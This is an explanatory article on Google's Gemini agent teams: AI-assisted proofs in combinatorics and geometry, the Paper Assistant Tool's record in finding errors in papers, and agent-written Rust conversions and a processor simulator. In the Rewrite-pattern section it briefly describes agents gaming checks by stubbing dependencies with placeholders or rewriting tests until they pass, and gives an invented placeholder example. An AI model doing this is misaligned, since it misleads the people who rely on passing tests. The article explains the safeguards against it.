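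Many of the calculations use interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose it has to prove that *x*² − *x* + 1 is positive for every *x* from 0 to 1. Over the whole interval, *x*² lies between 0 and 1 and −*x* between −1 and 0, so the total lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out 0. If the computer treats the two halves of the interval separately, it gets totals between 0.5 and 1.25 and between 0.25 and 1.5, which proves the claim. In one part of the real proof, the group needed 45,425 such pieces and checked each at two levels of precision. Where the margin shrinks to zero or a quantity grows without limit, no finite number of pieces is enough, so the proof uses algebraic estimates instead.

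Chen and colleagues credit AI with the "overwhelming majority of the novel ideas and results" in the paper. The CUHK team provided one of the main lower bounds directly, and in some phases people had to tell the agents which variables to use or which estimates would close the remaining regions. They say the model worked without any human input in other phases, including the move from the balanced to the general case. This is hard to reconcile with the CUHK team having supplied the formula for the general case. The model probably worked alone once it had the formula.

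A count of ideas is also a poor measure of their importance. The reduction to four numbers and the choice of formula are only two ideas, but all the agents' later work depends on them. People also made the decision to send the counterexamples to Hong Kong, which mattered too. But the agents' counterexamples started the collaboration, and it is far from clear that seven people could have worked through all the regions alone.

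The proof does not test /teamwork on its own, because members of the group also used Anthropic and OpenAI models for further ideas, checks and criticism. Google has also kept some of Stellar Colosseum's collaboration features internal.

### Five groups in one week

Vu and Tran had proved the conjecture independently of Chen and colleagues, by a different method, and the two groups agreed to post their papers at the same time, on September 21–22. Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026) published a third proof, with its own Lean version, in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*. According to Chen and colleagues, Mahdavifar and Beirami disclosed that AI systems had produced the detailed derivations under their general direction.

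Kramer and Saglam (2026), in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise*, report having one proof by September 17 and a simpler one by September 20. OpenAI released two more proofs on October 6, both dated September 24. The theorem is therefore about as secure as a new theorem can be, but Google's agents were not the only way to prove it.

Kramer and Saglam's simpler proof is also far shorter. Like Chen and colleagues, they use induction on the number of bits, but they place an intermediate quantity *Q* between the information and its conjectured limit. If *μ* is the probability of a yes, then

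*Q* = (1 − 2*α*)² *h*(*μ*) − [(1 − 2*α*)² − (1 − *h*(*α*))] × 4*μ*(1 − *μ*)

For the question of whether the first two bits are both 1, *μ* is 1/4, and with *α* = 0.1 the three values are 0.397, 0.437 and 0.531. Each step of the induction fixes one received bit, leaving a shorter string. That bit must be only weakly linked to the answer. Such a bit always exists when there are two or more bits, because no answer can depend strongly on two independent bits at once.

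The Google–CUHK paper is so long partly because it includes proofs of even the results it cites. Even so, the short proof suggests that the division into so many regions came from the chosen method rather than the problem. The human strategy gave the agents a workable approach, but it may also have committed them to much more calculation than the problem required.

The proofs have already led to further results. In *Stability of the Courtade-Kumar inequality* (2026), Vu and Tran show that when there is some noise but *Y* is still useful, only a single bit or its opposite reaches the limit. If a person may keep *k* answers instead of one, keeping *k* of the original bits is not always best. Other researchers had found counterexamples for *k* of 11 or more, and Mahdavifar and Beirami found them for every *k* from 8 upwards. They conjecture that keeping the original bits is best for *k* from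 2 to 7, but nobody has proved this.

### Lehmer's problem: an agent and its researchers in conversation

In October, Chervonyi, Gukov and Luong (2026) reported a different kind of work in *Breaking the high-degree barrier in Lehmer's problem with a human-AI discovery loop*. It concerns the Mahler measure of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. This is the absolute value of the leading coefficient multiplied by the absolute values of all the roots, including complex ones, that lie outside the circle of radius 1 around zero.

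For example, *x*² − 3*x* + 1 has the roots 2.618 and 0.382, so its Mahler measure is 2.618. Both roots of *x*² + *x* + 1 lie on the unit circle, so its measure is 1, the lowest possible value. In 1933 Lehmer asked whether the measure can exceed 1 by an arbitrarily small amount. His best example has degree 10 and a measure of about 1.17628. Nobody has found a smaller measure above 1, and exhaustive searches have ruled one out up to degree 54.

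There are more than 10³⁴⁹ candidates of degree 1,000, even counting only those whose coefficients stay between −2 and 2 and read the same in both directions. Earlier systematic searches had stopped at degree 180. Chervonyi and colleagues connected internal versions of Gemini, including Gemini 4 Argon, to Antigravity. The agent wrote search programs, tested them locally and launched large searches on Google's cloud. The researchers then studied the results with the agent and changed what it searched for.

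The most useful change came from a pattern. In many of the best polynomials, a short block of coefficients repeated from both ends towards the middle. The next search looked only at polynomials built this way, and it produced 447 of the 824 best results from the searches. Multiplying by a suitable polynomial of measure 1 makes the repeating blocks cancel and leaves the Mahler measure unchanged. At degree 188, multiplying by 1 + *x* + … + *x*⁶ leaves seven terms:

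*x*¹⁹⁴ + *x*¹⁸³ + *x*¹⁰⁸ + *x*⁹⁷ + *x*⁸⁶ + *x*¹¹ + 1

Decades earlier, the mathematician David Boyd studied a formula for polynomials whose measures approach 1.255434 as the degree grows. The usual one-parameter version skips nearly half of the even degrees. Chervonyi and colleagues built a five-parameter version that gives, for every even degree from 12 to 2,000, a polynomial that doesn't factor and has a measure below 1.255434. A polynomial of odd degree can't have such a small measure unless it factors. For higher degrees, they prove that the formula always gives a candidate of the right degree, but they have not checked the measures.

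Of the 91 degrees with published values, the searches matched 85 and improved six. Only one of the six, degree 178, is in the range that others had searched systematically. Its measure fell from 1.25205 to 1.25163. The other five are between 188 and 250, where the published values were isolated and up to 0.033 higher, so they were easier to beat. Most of the remaining records are for degrees with no published value. The team tested exactly whether each polynomial factors, but calculated the measures from numerical roots, not in Lean. It released the polynomials, so others can repeat both checks.

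Lehmer's question remains open. Each polynomial gives only an upper limit on the smallest measure at its degree, but proving a gap above 1 requires a single lower limit above 1 that holds for every degree. The best general lower limit, from 1979, falls towards 1 as the degree grows. Chervonyi and colleagues regard their results as evidence for a gap, since five search methods all ended up near 1.2554. That evidence is weak, because the searches covered a tiny share of the candidates and the methods mostly favoured polynomials with few terms or repeating patterns. The team itself asks whether much smaller values might occur at arbitrarily high degrees.

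Chervonyi and colleagues describe an agent in conversation with researchers, so their paper is evidence of what people can do with Antigravity. It is not evidence of what /teamwork can do, because /teamwork uses a team of agents that works alone under an orchestrator.

### The 70-year-old problem: covering a solid with smaller copies

The 70-year-old problem in 雷峰网's headline is the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture. Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić (2026) published the experimental agents' proof in *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* on November 26, 13 days after Google's post. They don't attribute the proof to /teamwork.

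The conjecture concerns how many smaller copies of a convex shape, one with no dents or holes, are needed to cover it if the copies may overlap but not rotate. A square needs four, because each smaller copy can cover only one of its corners. A cube needs eight for the same reason. Hadwiger conjectured in 1957 that four copies are enough for every flat convex shape, eight for every solid one, and 2^*d* in *d* dimensions. Levi had already proved the flat case. For solids, the smallest number proven to be enough for every convex shape was 16 in 1999 and 14 in 2023.

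Aiger and colleagues use an equivalent problem about light, which is to illuminate the solid's whole surface with eight directions. A direction illuminates a point on the surface if a short step from the point in that direction leads inside the solid. Any direction and its opposite together illuminate everything except the outline, the curve that forms the edge of the solid's silhouette when viewed along that direction. The remaining six directions must illuminate the outline.

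Aiger and colleagues measure the outline in units that depend on the solid's own width in each direction, and prove that one direction can illuminate any arc shorter than 2. Six directions are therefore enough for an outline shorter than 12. For a cube whose edges have length 2, the outline from a typical viewpoint has six edges and a length of exactly 12, so the argument narrowly fails. They therefore treat cubes and other parallelepipeds (slanted boxes) separately, and cover each with eight copies at two-thirds of its size. For every other solid, they show that some viewpoint gives an outline shorter than 12.

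To find that viewpoint, they wrap the solid in polyhedra that fit ever more closely and average the lengths of the polyhedra's outlines over all viewpoints. This works because the solid's own outline cannot be longer than the limit of the polyhedra's outlines. For a ball of radius 1, the zigzag outlines of the polyhedra average about 8, while the true outline is a circle of length 6.28. Proving the conjecture for simpler solids and taking a limit would not have been enough, because smooth solids that need only four copies each can come as close as anyone likes to a cube, which needs eight.

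The agents also wrote the Lean version. Aiger and colleagues print its 18-line statement of the theorem in the paper, so mathematicians can compare it with the conjecture. The conjecture remains open in four or more dimensions. *Fractional illumination and the optimal exponential rate in Hadwiger's covering conjecture* (2026) gives a general upper limit of roughly 2^*d* × *d* log *d* copies. Older limits grew roughly like 4^*d*.

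### Who gets the credit

Unlike GPT-5.4 Pro's paper on Knuth's even case, all three papers list only people as authors and describe the AI's part in the text.

| | Boolean functions | Lehmer's problem | Hadwiger's conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Stellar Colosseum, plus other companies' models | Gemini in Antigravity | Experimental set-up on Gemini 4 Carbon |
| People's part in the mathematics | Method, general formula, a main lower bound, guidance | Choice of searches and interpretation of results, together with the agent | "Minimal human steering" |
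| AI's part | Counterexamples, most of the new ideas, calculations, help with Lean | Programs, searches, analysis | Proof and Lean version |
| Authors | Four from Google, three from CUHK | Three from Google DeepMind | Two from Google, one from the University of Illinois |

The Hadwiger proof is the strongest case for agents working largely by themselves, but Aiger and colleagues don't say what the "minimal" steering involved. It could have been a few instructions to continue, or a substantial hint such as a suggestion to use the version about light, which mathematicians had known since 1960. The Lean check establishes whether the proof is correct but doesn't show who thought of it.

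Authorship in these papers does not always mean having found the proof. Aiger and Žužić did what steering there was, and Har-Peled, the author from Illinois, joined them in verifying the mathematics and preparing the paper. In the Boolean paper, three of the seven authors had devised the method before the agents started. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, as mathematicians usually do, so readers have to look in the short statements about AI to see who did what.

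## Can the agents find mistakes in published proofs?

Google's agents have found serious mistakes in other people's proofs, including one the authors had missed for months. The best evidence comes from the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), Google's Gemini-based system for checking manuscripts, rather than from /teamwork. Deep Review, the document checker Google offers alongside /teamwork, grew out of PAT. Google's researchers have measured how often PAT finds a known mistake, but they haven't published how often it wrongly flags a correct proof.

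### Gaps, Lean versions and simpler proofs

A gap in a proof is a step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The theorem may still be true, because another argument may fill the gap. Sometimes the mistake affects only a side claim, as when Google's agents found counterexamples to a generalised statement about Boolean functions.

Agents can also rewrite a known proof in Lean. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the project, reports that the proof took 11 days and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Lean's main library.

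Mathematicians had accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so the Lean version made an old result more certain. It doesn't show that every published step was right, because an agent can repair or bypass a faulty step. To find out whether the original had a gap, somebody has to compare the two proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody has done them systematically.

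A simpler proof is useful to readers, but it isn't evidence that a longer one is wrong. Kramer and Saglam's short proof of the Boolean function conjecture, for example, didn't reveal any mistake in the much longer proof from Google and CUHK.

### How PAT checks a paper

Giving a language model a whole paper and asking for mistakes is the easiest way to check it, but works poorly for long proofs. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking one difficult lemma can take so much intermediate reasoning that the model runs out of context before it reaches the rest.

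Asking many times creates a different problem. In their example, each call raises ten objections and has a 10% chance of finding the one critical error. Ten calls then leave the author with about 100 objections to read, and if the calls are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of them found the error. PAT divides the work instead:

1. A segmenter agent groups the pages by theme, such as theory or experiments. The groups can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive.
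2. The same agent gives each group a computing budget, with more for dense or complex material.
3. Review agents check each group in depth, with the full paper available for context.
4. A synthesis agent merges their reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google Search to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

### A test on 29 known errors

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on papers from SPOT, a collection of manuscripts with verified mistakes that led to corrections or retractions. They used only the mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, a total of 26 papers and 29 errors. An automated grader decided whether each report described the known error, and one of the researchers checked every decision.

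| Method | Errors found | Errors missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 13 | 55.2% |
| PAT using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 3 | 89.7% |

The model was the same, so this large improvement came from better organisation, although PAT also used more computation. The sample had only 29 errors, so the results are compatible with a true detection rate from about 74% to 96%.

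The test may also have been easier than checking a new paper. Somebody had already noticed each of these errors, and errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to find. The model's training data could have included a correction or retraction notice. PAT's synthesis agent could also have found one through Google Search, and Jayaram and colleagues don't say whether they blocked this.

The biggest omission is the number of false alarms. If 5 papers in 100 contain a fatal error, a checker that finds all five but also wrongly reports a fatal error in 10% of the sound papers raises about twice as many false alarms as real ones. PAT's result on SPOT doesn't rule this out. Jayaram and colleagues argue that nearly all the authors in the test would have caught their errors by using PAT, but this assumes that they would have recognised the right objection among the others.

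### One error, step by step

Jayaram and colleagues describe one of the errors in enough detail to follow. It is in David Blecher's 2024 paper *A missing theorem on dual spaces*. The paper deals with Banach spaces, which are collections of vectors that have lengths, and with operator spaces, in which matrices of vectors also have sizes.

The paper's main theorem depended on the claim that every contractive real-linear map between "minimal" operator spaces is completely contractive. A map is contractive if it never makes a vector longer, and completely contractive if applying it to every entry of a matrix never makes the matrix larger either. Real-linear maps respect multiplication by real numbers but not necessarily by the imaginary number *i*. In minimal spaces, contractive maps that respect both are completely contractive, so it would be easy to assume that the same holds for real-linear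 maps.

**What the agents found.** A single call to Gemini accepted the claim. PAT constructed a counterexample. Jayaram and colleagues don't print it, but a small one shows what can go wrong. Take the map that sends a pair of complex numbers (*z*, *w*) to the real part of *z* plus *i* times the real part of *w*. It never makes a pair longer. Now apply it to each entry of a two-by-two matrix:

```
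(1, 0)   (0, −1)               1   −i
                    becomes
(0, 1)   (1,  0)               i    1
```

The size of a matrix of numbers is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The matrix on the right has size 2, and it turns (1, *i*) into (2, 2*i*), which is twice as long. To measure the matrix on the left, we replace each pair (*z*, *w*) with *sz* + *tw*, using the same *s* and *t* throughout, with |*s*|² + |*t*|² at most 1. The largest size we can get is √2, or about 1.41. So the map enlarges a matrix, although it never lengthens a vector.

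Jayaram and colleagues judged that the gap was fatal to the main theorem. The case shows that PAT can refute a plausible claim in specialised mathematics, but experts had already recognised the mistake, because SPOT includes only papers whose errors led to a correction or retraction.

### An error that reviewers had missed

Gemini found a new error in a cryptography paper by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who claimed to have constructed SNARGs for NP from LWE. A SNARG is a very short proof that a computer can check quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. LWE (learning with errors) is a standard assumption that certain noisy equations are hard to solve. Earlier constructions needed idealised models, less testable assumptions or cryptography too cumbersome to use, so their construction would have been a major result.

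Mohnblatt (2026) tells the story in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, on the zkSecurity blog. Cryptographers celebrated the preprint, but a few days later Guan announced a bug that the authors did not know how to fix. They later removed the claim about LWE and kept other parts of the paper. Mohnblatt learned of the model's role from a collection of Google case studies co-authored by Guan and Yogev. Google had used Gemini as an adversarial reviewer, instructed to look for faults.

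The authors' withdrawal is strong evidence that the objection was right, since they had every reason to defend their result. But this case was selected because it succeeded, and we can't tell from successes alone how many correct papers the same method would have objected to. The case also didn't involve /teamwork.

### The trial at STOC 2026

Google tried PAT on unpublished work in November 2025, before the submission deadline for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Participation was optional, and Woodruff promised authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the programme committee would not see the reviews. Each author received a summary of the paper, a list of possible mistakes and improvements, and a list of minor corrections.

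Google didn't publish an exact number of papers for STOC. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions there and at the International Conference on Machine Learning together. ICML puts its own share at about 4,500, so STOC's was probably around 200. Both trials used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the 89.7% from the SPOT test doesn't apply to them. The authors who answered Google's surveys reported:

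| Answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Improved clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Published figures for helpfulness at STOC vary. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) gives 97% among respondents who allowed Google to publish their answers. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) gives 94%. The difference hardly matters, because neither figure measures accuracy.

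An author can be pleased with a review that contains one valuable comment and nine wrong ones, or with one that missed a fatal error, since nobody may have found that error yet. The answers about whether the feedback was factual come closest to measuring false alarms, and they are much less positive. At STOC, barely more than half of the respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. This is a share of authors, not of comments, so it can't be converted into an error rate.

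The theory gaps are better evidence that PAT is useful. About 14 STOC authors (11.6%) spent more than an hour on a repair, which suggests that they took the problem seriously. One wrote that PAT had found an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the higher figure at ICML reflects less rigorous theory in machine-learning papers. That is plausible, but Google had also changed PAT between the trials. Andreas and colleagues add that the 35.4% covers only respondents whose papers had theoretical results.

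Authors also reported that PAT sometimes misread PDFs, relied on outdated knowledge or called a correct argument wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have addressed the first two problems but are still working on the third. An expert may lose only a few minutes to a false objection, but a student might abandon a sound proof because of it.

Google could estimate how many errors PAT overlooks by following the STOC papers through peer review and recording the mistakes people find that PAT missed. The count would be a minimum, because STOC reviewers rarely check an entire proof.

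### Deep Review

Google released Deep Review to the public on October 14, 2026. By then, its pilots at four conferences had covered more than 15,000 manuscripts, according to *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026). A user uploads a technical document and can choose how much effort the model spends on it. Agents then examine the document section by section, much as in PAT. After 10 to 20 minutes, the user receives a summary, suggestions, and lists of major and minor issues. Each comment is attached to the relevant passage. Users get two free reviews a week, according to *No. 030* (Torres, 2026).

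The accuracy figure that the press quotes for Deep Review is PAT's result on the 29 known errors. The released tool may do better with newer models, or worse on documents unlike the mathematics and computer science papers for which Google designed PAT. *A review of Google’s AI paper checker* (Byrnes, 2026) calls it "impressive, flawed, and historic". *AI同行评审即将登场* (冯, 2026) reports that the publisher Springer Nature is already testing an assistant for peer reviewers that draws on Google's experience with the tool. False alarms would matter more in peer review, because a reviewer who trusts one could reject someone else's correct paper.

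Jayaram and colleagues warn that tools like Deep Review could also make weak papers harder to recognise. Authors may use them to remove the obvious faults, and reviewers would then have to work harder to find the deeper problems.

Researchers can also set up their own checks in Antigravity. In *AI-Driven Research in EconCS Tutorial*, Dütting and Paes Leme (2026) recommend giving the agent a specific part of the paper, preferably as LaTeX source (the text from which mathematicians produce their PDFs), which avoids errors in reading the PDF. Their other advice, such as having agents try both to prove and to disprove a doubtful claim and using fresh agents as checkers, resembles the Long Proof pattern. They add that a person should check the work once the agents have found nothing wrong.

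### Citation Checker

A proof can also fail because it cites a theorem that doesn't exist or is weaker than the author needs. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) introduced Antigravity's Citation Checker on December 1. The tool compares an author's claims with the sources cited for them, according to *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks and Data Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026). It could therefore detect when an author leaves out one of a cited theorem's conditions. But if the cited paper is wrong, a claim can match it and still be false.

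## How well do the teams write, convert and repair software?

Google's agent teams have written a processor simulator from scratch, converted two large C++ programs to Rust and made two open-source libraries faster. In most of these cases a good check already existed, such as a test suite or another program to compare with. The results are strong on what those checks measure, but much less is known about security, ease of maintenance and behaviour that no test covers.

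| Program | What the team did | Main checks | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V simulator | Wrote it from scratch | Comparison with a reference simulator; cycle counts on unseen programs | Google |
| Zircon kernel | Converted the remaining C++ to Rust | The kernel's unit tests; starting up on ARM hardware | Google |
| libgav1 video decoder | Rewrote it in Rust | Identical video output; speed measurements | Google |
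| Eigen and ParlayHash | Made existing code faster | Speed and memory measurements | Google and the libraries' maintainers |

### New code: a simulated processor

A processor simulator is a program that imitates a processor, so engineers can test a chip design before paying to manufacture it. A simple simulator only has to produce the right answers. The one Google presented in August is also cycle-accurate, meaning it predicts how many cycles (clock ticks) the processor would need. It imitates a processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a chip can execute.

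Predicting the number of cycles is hard because a modern processor works on many instructions at once. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) explains that processors split each instruction into stages so that instructions can overlap, but one that needs an earlier result can delay the others. An out-of-order processor runs later instructions whose inputs are ready during the wait.

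In the invented example below, reading from memory takes 20 cycles, a multiplication takes three and an addition takes one. The processor can start one instruction per cycle.

| Instruction | Must wait for | Cycles, in order | Cycles, out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read *a* from memory | – | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| 2. *b* = *a* + 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 3. *c* = *d* × *e* | – | 22–24 | 2–4 |
| 4. *f* = *c* + 1 | 3 | 25 | 5 |

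The out-of-order processor finishes after 21 cycles instead of 25. It holds back the results of instructions 3 and 4 until the first two have finished, so the program behaves as if the instructions had run in order. It also predicts which way a program will branch and starts running the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and loses the time it spent on them. A cycle-accurate simulator has to reproduce all these waits, overlaps and wrong predictions.

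The timing reference for Google's agents was the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine (BOOM), an open-source RISC-V processor design. According to Chipyard's *Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine (BOOM)*, it has ten stages in principle, from fetching an instruction to committing its result, but the current version combines some of them, leaving seven. Google calls the reference "hardware ground truth". BOOM is a design that engineers can turn into a chip, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean that anyone measured a manufactured chip.

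The agents checked the simulator's answers and its timing separately. To check the answers, they compared their simulator step by step with a reference simulator whose source code they could not read. If the two first disagreed about a stored number after four million instructions, for example, the agents would know almost exactly where to look for the error. Without the comparison, the error might show up only much later, when the simulated machine crashed for no obvious reason. The simulator also started xv6, a small operating system for teaching, and reached its command prompt.

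Hiding the reference program's source code prevented the agents from copying it. This was a sensible precaution, since the agents that built an operating system in May had at first consulted old conversations. But the simulator's agents could still use the reference program to get the right answer for any input they chose. Most programmers of new software have no such program. A team that builds a new booking system, for example, can only compare it with a customer's description. The simulator's agents therefore had a task closer to converting a program than "from scratch" suggests.

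The simulator's timing, measured in cycles, was off by an average of 0.71% on programs that the agents had not seen. Testing on unseen programs matters because agents could otherwise adjust the simulated delays until the timing was right for the programs they knew.

A low average can still include a large error. If nine programs are off by 0.1% and one by 6.2%, the average is 0.71%. Errors can also cancel out within a program. A simulator that makes memory too slow and wrong guesses cause too little delay could still get the total time right, but an engineer using it would overestimate the benefit of adding more cache (fast memory close to the processor). The 0.71% is good evidence that the simulator imitates an existing design well, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effect of changing a design.

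Some errors also occur too rarely for ordinary tests to catch. *Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced* describes processor bugs that require such a complicated sequence of events that neither random instructions nor purpose-written tests reveal them. A simulator has to handle the same rare sequences. The paper cites an estimate that checking takes up 53% of the hardware design cycle.

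Comparing answers also misses the traces that discarded instructions leave in the cache. The Meltdown attack, made public in 2018, used such traces to read secret data. Security researchers who wanted to use the agents' simulator to study similar attacks would first have to check that it reproduces these traces.

### How the Rewrite pattern works

Google is converting C and C++ programs to Rust mainly to make them more secure. A faulty C++ program can write past the end of a list in memory and overwrite whatever comes next, and attackers use such errors to take control of computers. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors, and a Rust program normally stops instead of writing past the end of a list. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in blocks marked `unsafe`. A kernel needs such blocks because it controls the hardware directly.

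The Rewrite pattern has two main rules. Agents convert a module only when everything it depends on compiles, and they test the result with the original, unaltered test suite. According to Cornelißen, the rules should stop agents from replacing dependencies with placeholders or rewriting tests until they pass. Here is an invented placeholder of the kind the pattern has to guard against:

```rust
// Should count the free pages of memory,
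// but always gives the same answer
fn free_pages() -> usize {
    1_000_000
}
```

If another module used this placeholder to check for enough memory before starting a program, it would compile and pass many tests, but it would always start the program, even when memory was short.

The placeholder compiles, so the first rule alone can't catch it. The function's module also has its own old tests, and the placeholder fails if one of them uses some memory and checks that the count falls. If no test checks the count, the placeholder satisfies both rules, and the team depends on its Auditor or a human reviewer to notice it.

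The first rule also needs an exception for modules that depend on each other, since each would have to wait for the other. Agents have to convert such modules together or separate them first.

The second rule affects the structure of the new code, because the old tests call each module in a particular way and the converted module has to accept the same calls. This makes the conversion safer, since the rest of the program can stay as it is. It can also produce Rust code organised like C++, which may be harder to maintain than code designed for Rust. The tests can't detect this problem because they check only what the code does.

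### Zircon: 800,000 lines in two weeks

Zircon is the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system. Cornelißen reports that a quarter of the kernel was already in Rust and that a team using Gemini 4 Argon converted the remaining C++ in two weeks. The new code passes all of the kernel's unit tests and boots on ARM processors, the type found in most phones.

Accounts differ on what the 800,000 lines were. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, an iMagazine article on Google's September announcement, Hałas (2026) writes that Google's agents were working on more than 800,000 lines of C and C++, while Cornelißen writes that they produced about 800,000 lines of Rust. Both could be right, because a program can be about as long in Rust as in C or C++.

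If the team wrote 800,000 lines in two weeks, a person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 2,700 hours to review them, well over a year of full-time work. Review could therefore take much longer than the conversion. Antipov (2026) reports in *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси* that Google puts converted code through automatic and manual checks, emulation and ordinary code review before using it in production. Passing the unit tests is an early step in that process.

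A unit test checks one small part of a program, but some of the worst faults in a kernel involve several parts. For example, one task may lock the memory records and wait for the process records, while another has locked the process records and is waiting for the memory records, so both wait forever. Each part can still pass its own tests, and Rust's compiler accepts the code because it uses memory safely.

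Booting is a broader test because many parts have to work together. But it takes the kernel through much the same sequence every time and ends quickly, so it would miss a fault that appears only after a week of use or with an unusual device attached.

Other agents have also produced kernels that boot. In *Ginux*, Kurtzer describes a new kernel, written mostly in Rust, that a coding agent produced in a single task over eleven days. A person set the architecture, the milestones and the conditions for acceptance. The kernel can start the user software of Rocky Linux 10, a version of Linux. Kurtzer calls it a research prototype and notes that it supports little hardware and has had no independent security audit.

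Zircon's team had a stricter task, because its code has to match an existing kernel and pass that kernel's tests. But Ginux shows that a working boot doesn't require a team of agents, and Kurtzer's caution about security applies equally to Zircon. The line count doesn't show how much of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, where the compiler offers less protection. If the share is large, converting the kernel will improve security less.

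### libgav1: correct first, fast later

libgav1 is Google's decoder for AV1, a format for compressed video. A decoder turns the compressed file back into pictures. Google's agents rewrote it in Rust, and the new version's output is identical to the original's. Cornelißen gives its size as about 170,000 lines of Rust, whereas 雷峰网 says that the original had about 170,000 lines of C++.

An AV1 video decoder is unusually easy to check because the standard specifies exactly what it should output for a valid file. An hour of high-definition video at 60 frames per second contains about 450 billion pixels, and a comparison program can detect a single wrong one.

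However, the first version ran at a quarter of the original's speed. If the original decoded 60 frames per second, the first version would decode 15, which is too slow for smooth playback. It became fast only after the agents received a speed target and profiling tools, which show where a program spends its time. The final version was 20 to 30% faster than the original, or 72 to 78 frames per second in this example.

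The slow decoder passed every test of its output, but someone still had to decide that speed mattered and how fast the decoder needed to be. This may be part of what Google Research means by collaboration with human experts, although Cornelißen doesn't say who set the target.

Much of a decoder's speed comes from SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, such as adding 16 pairs of pixels. Programmers often write separate SIMD code by hand for each type of processor. This code runs fast but is hard to maintain. They can instead write ordinary code structured so that the compiler can turn it into SIMD instructions.

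Antipov describes how an agent did this in an earlier libgav1 experiment that Google reported in September. The agent started with an existing Rust version and replaced 32,000 lines of SIMD code. It repeatedly measured the speed, studied the compiler's output and looked for safe Rust code that the compiler could convert. These two invented loops show the kind of change involved. Both average two rows of pixels, `a` and `b`, and store the result in `out`:

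```rust
// Version 1: looks up each pixel by its position
for i in 0..out.len() {
    out[i] = ((a[i] as u16 + b[i] as u16 + 1) / 2) as u8;
}

// Version 2: goes through the three rows side by side
for ((o, x), y) in out.iter_mut().zip(a).zip(b) {
    *o = ((*x as u16 + *y as u16 + 1) / 2) as u8;
}
```

In version 1, the program may have to check, for every pixel, that position `i` exists in both `a` and `b`. These checks can prevent the compiler from using SIMD instructions. Version 2 doesn't need them, because it stops at the end of the shortest row.

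The two loops give identical results when the rows have the same length. If `a` is too short, version 1 stops with an error, while version 2 leaves the remaining pixels unchanged and continues. A test that uses only valid videos might never reveal the difference, but a decoder also has to handle damaged files, including files that attackers damaged on purpose.

The September version was 2.7 times faster than the earlier Rust port and came close to the speed of the optimised C++. It probably had a different starting point from the version reported in November, because a decoder four times slower than the original would still be about 1.5 times slower after a 2.7-fold speedup.

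According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), Google's security team used AI to convert giflib, a library for reading GIF images, from C to Rust. The team tested the conversion with differential fuzzing, which involved generating large numbers of strange or damaged files, giving each to both versions and looking for differences. The new giflib was as fast as the old one, but the project also showed that people still need to oversee AI translations. The project was separate from /teamwork, but differential fuzzing would also suit libgav1 well.

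### A conversion outside Google

The speed of Google's conversions is impressive but not unique. AI agents converted Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the Zig language to Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Bun had 535,000 lines of Zig, so the agents converted about 49,000 lines a day. That is close to the rate for Zircon, but the comparison is rough because the Bun figure is for old code and the Zircon figure is probably for new code.

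Bun also seems to be further along, since Botmonster Tech lists it among the projects that have already replaced working code with Rust. Botmonster Tech concludes that one person with AI agents can now convert a large project if the tests are good. This fits Google's experience, since the Rewrite pattern also depends on the old test suite.

Many companies' older programs have few tests. A team would have to write some before converting anything, probably by recording what the old program does. Such tests would preserve old bugs too, so somebody who knows the program would have to decide which behaviour is intended.

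Google's results probably don't depend on having the best programming model either. Antipov reports that Argon scored 55% on FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering benchmark, behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 62.3%. These scores may not predict how well a model would handle a two-week conversion, but they give no reason to think that only Google's model could do this work.

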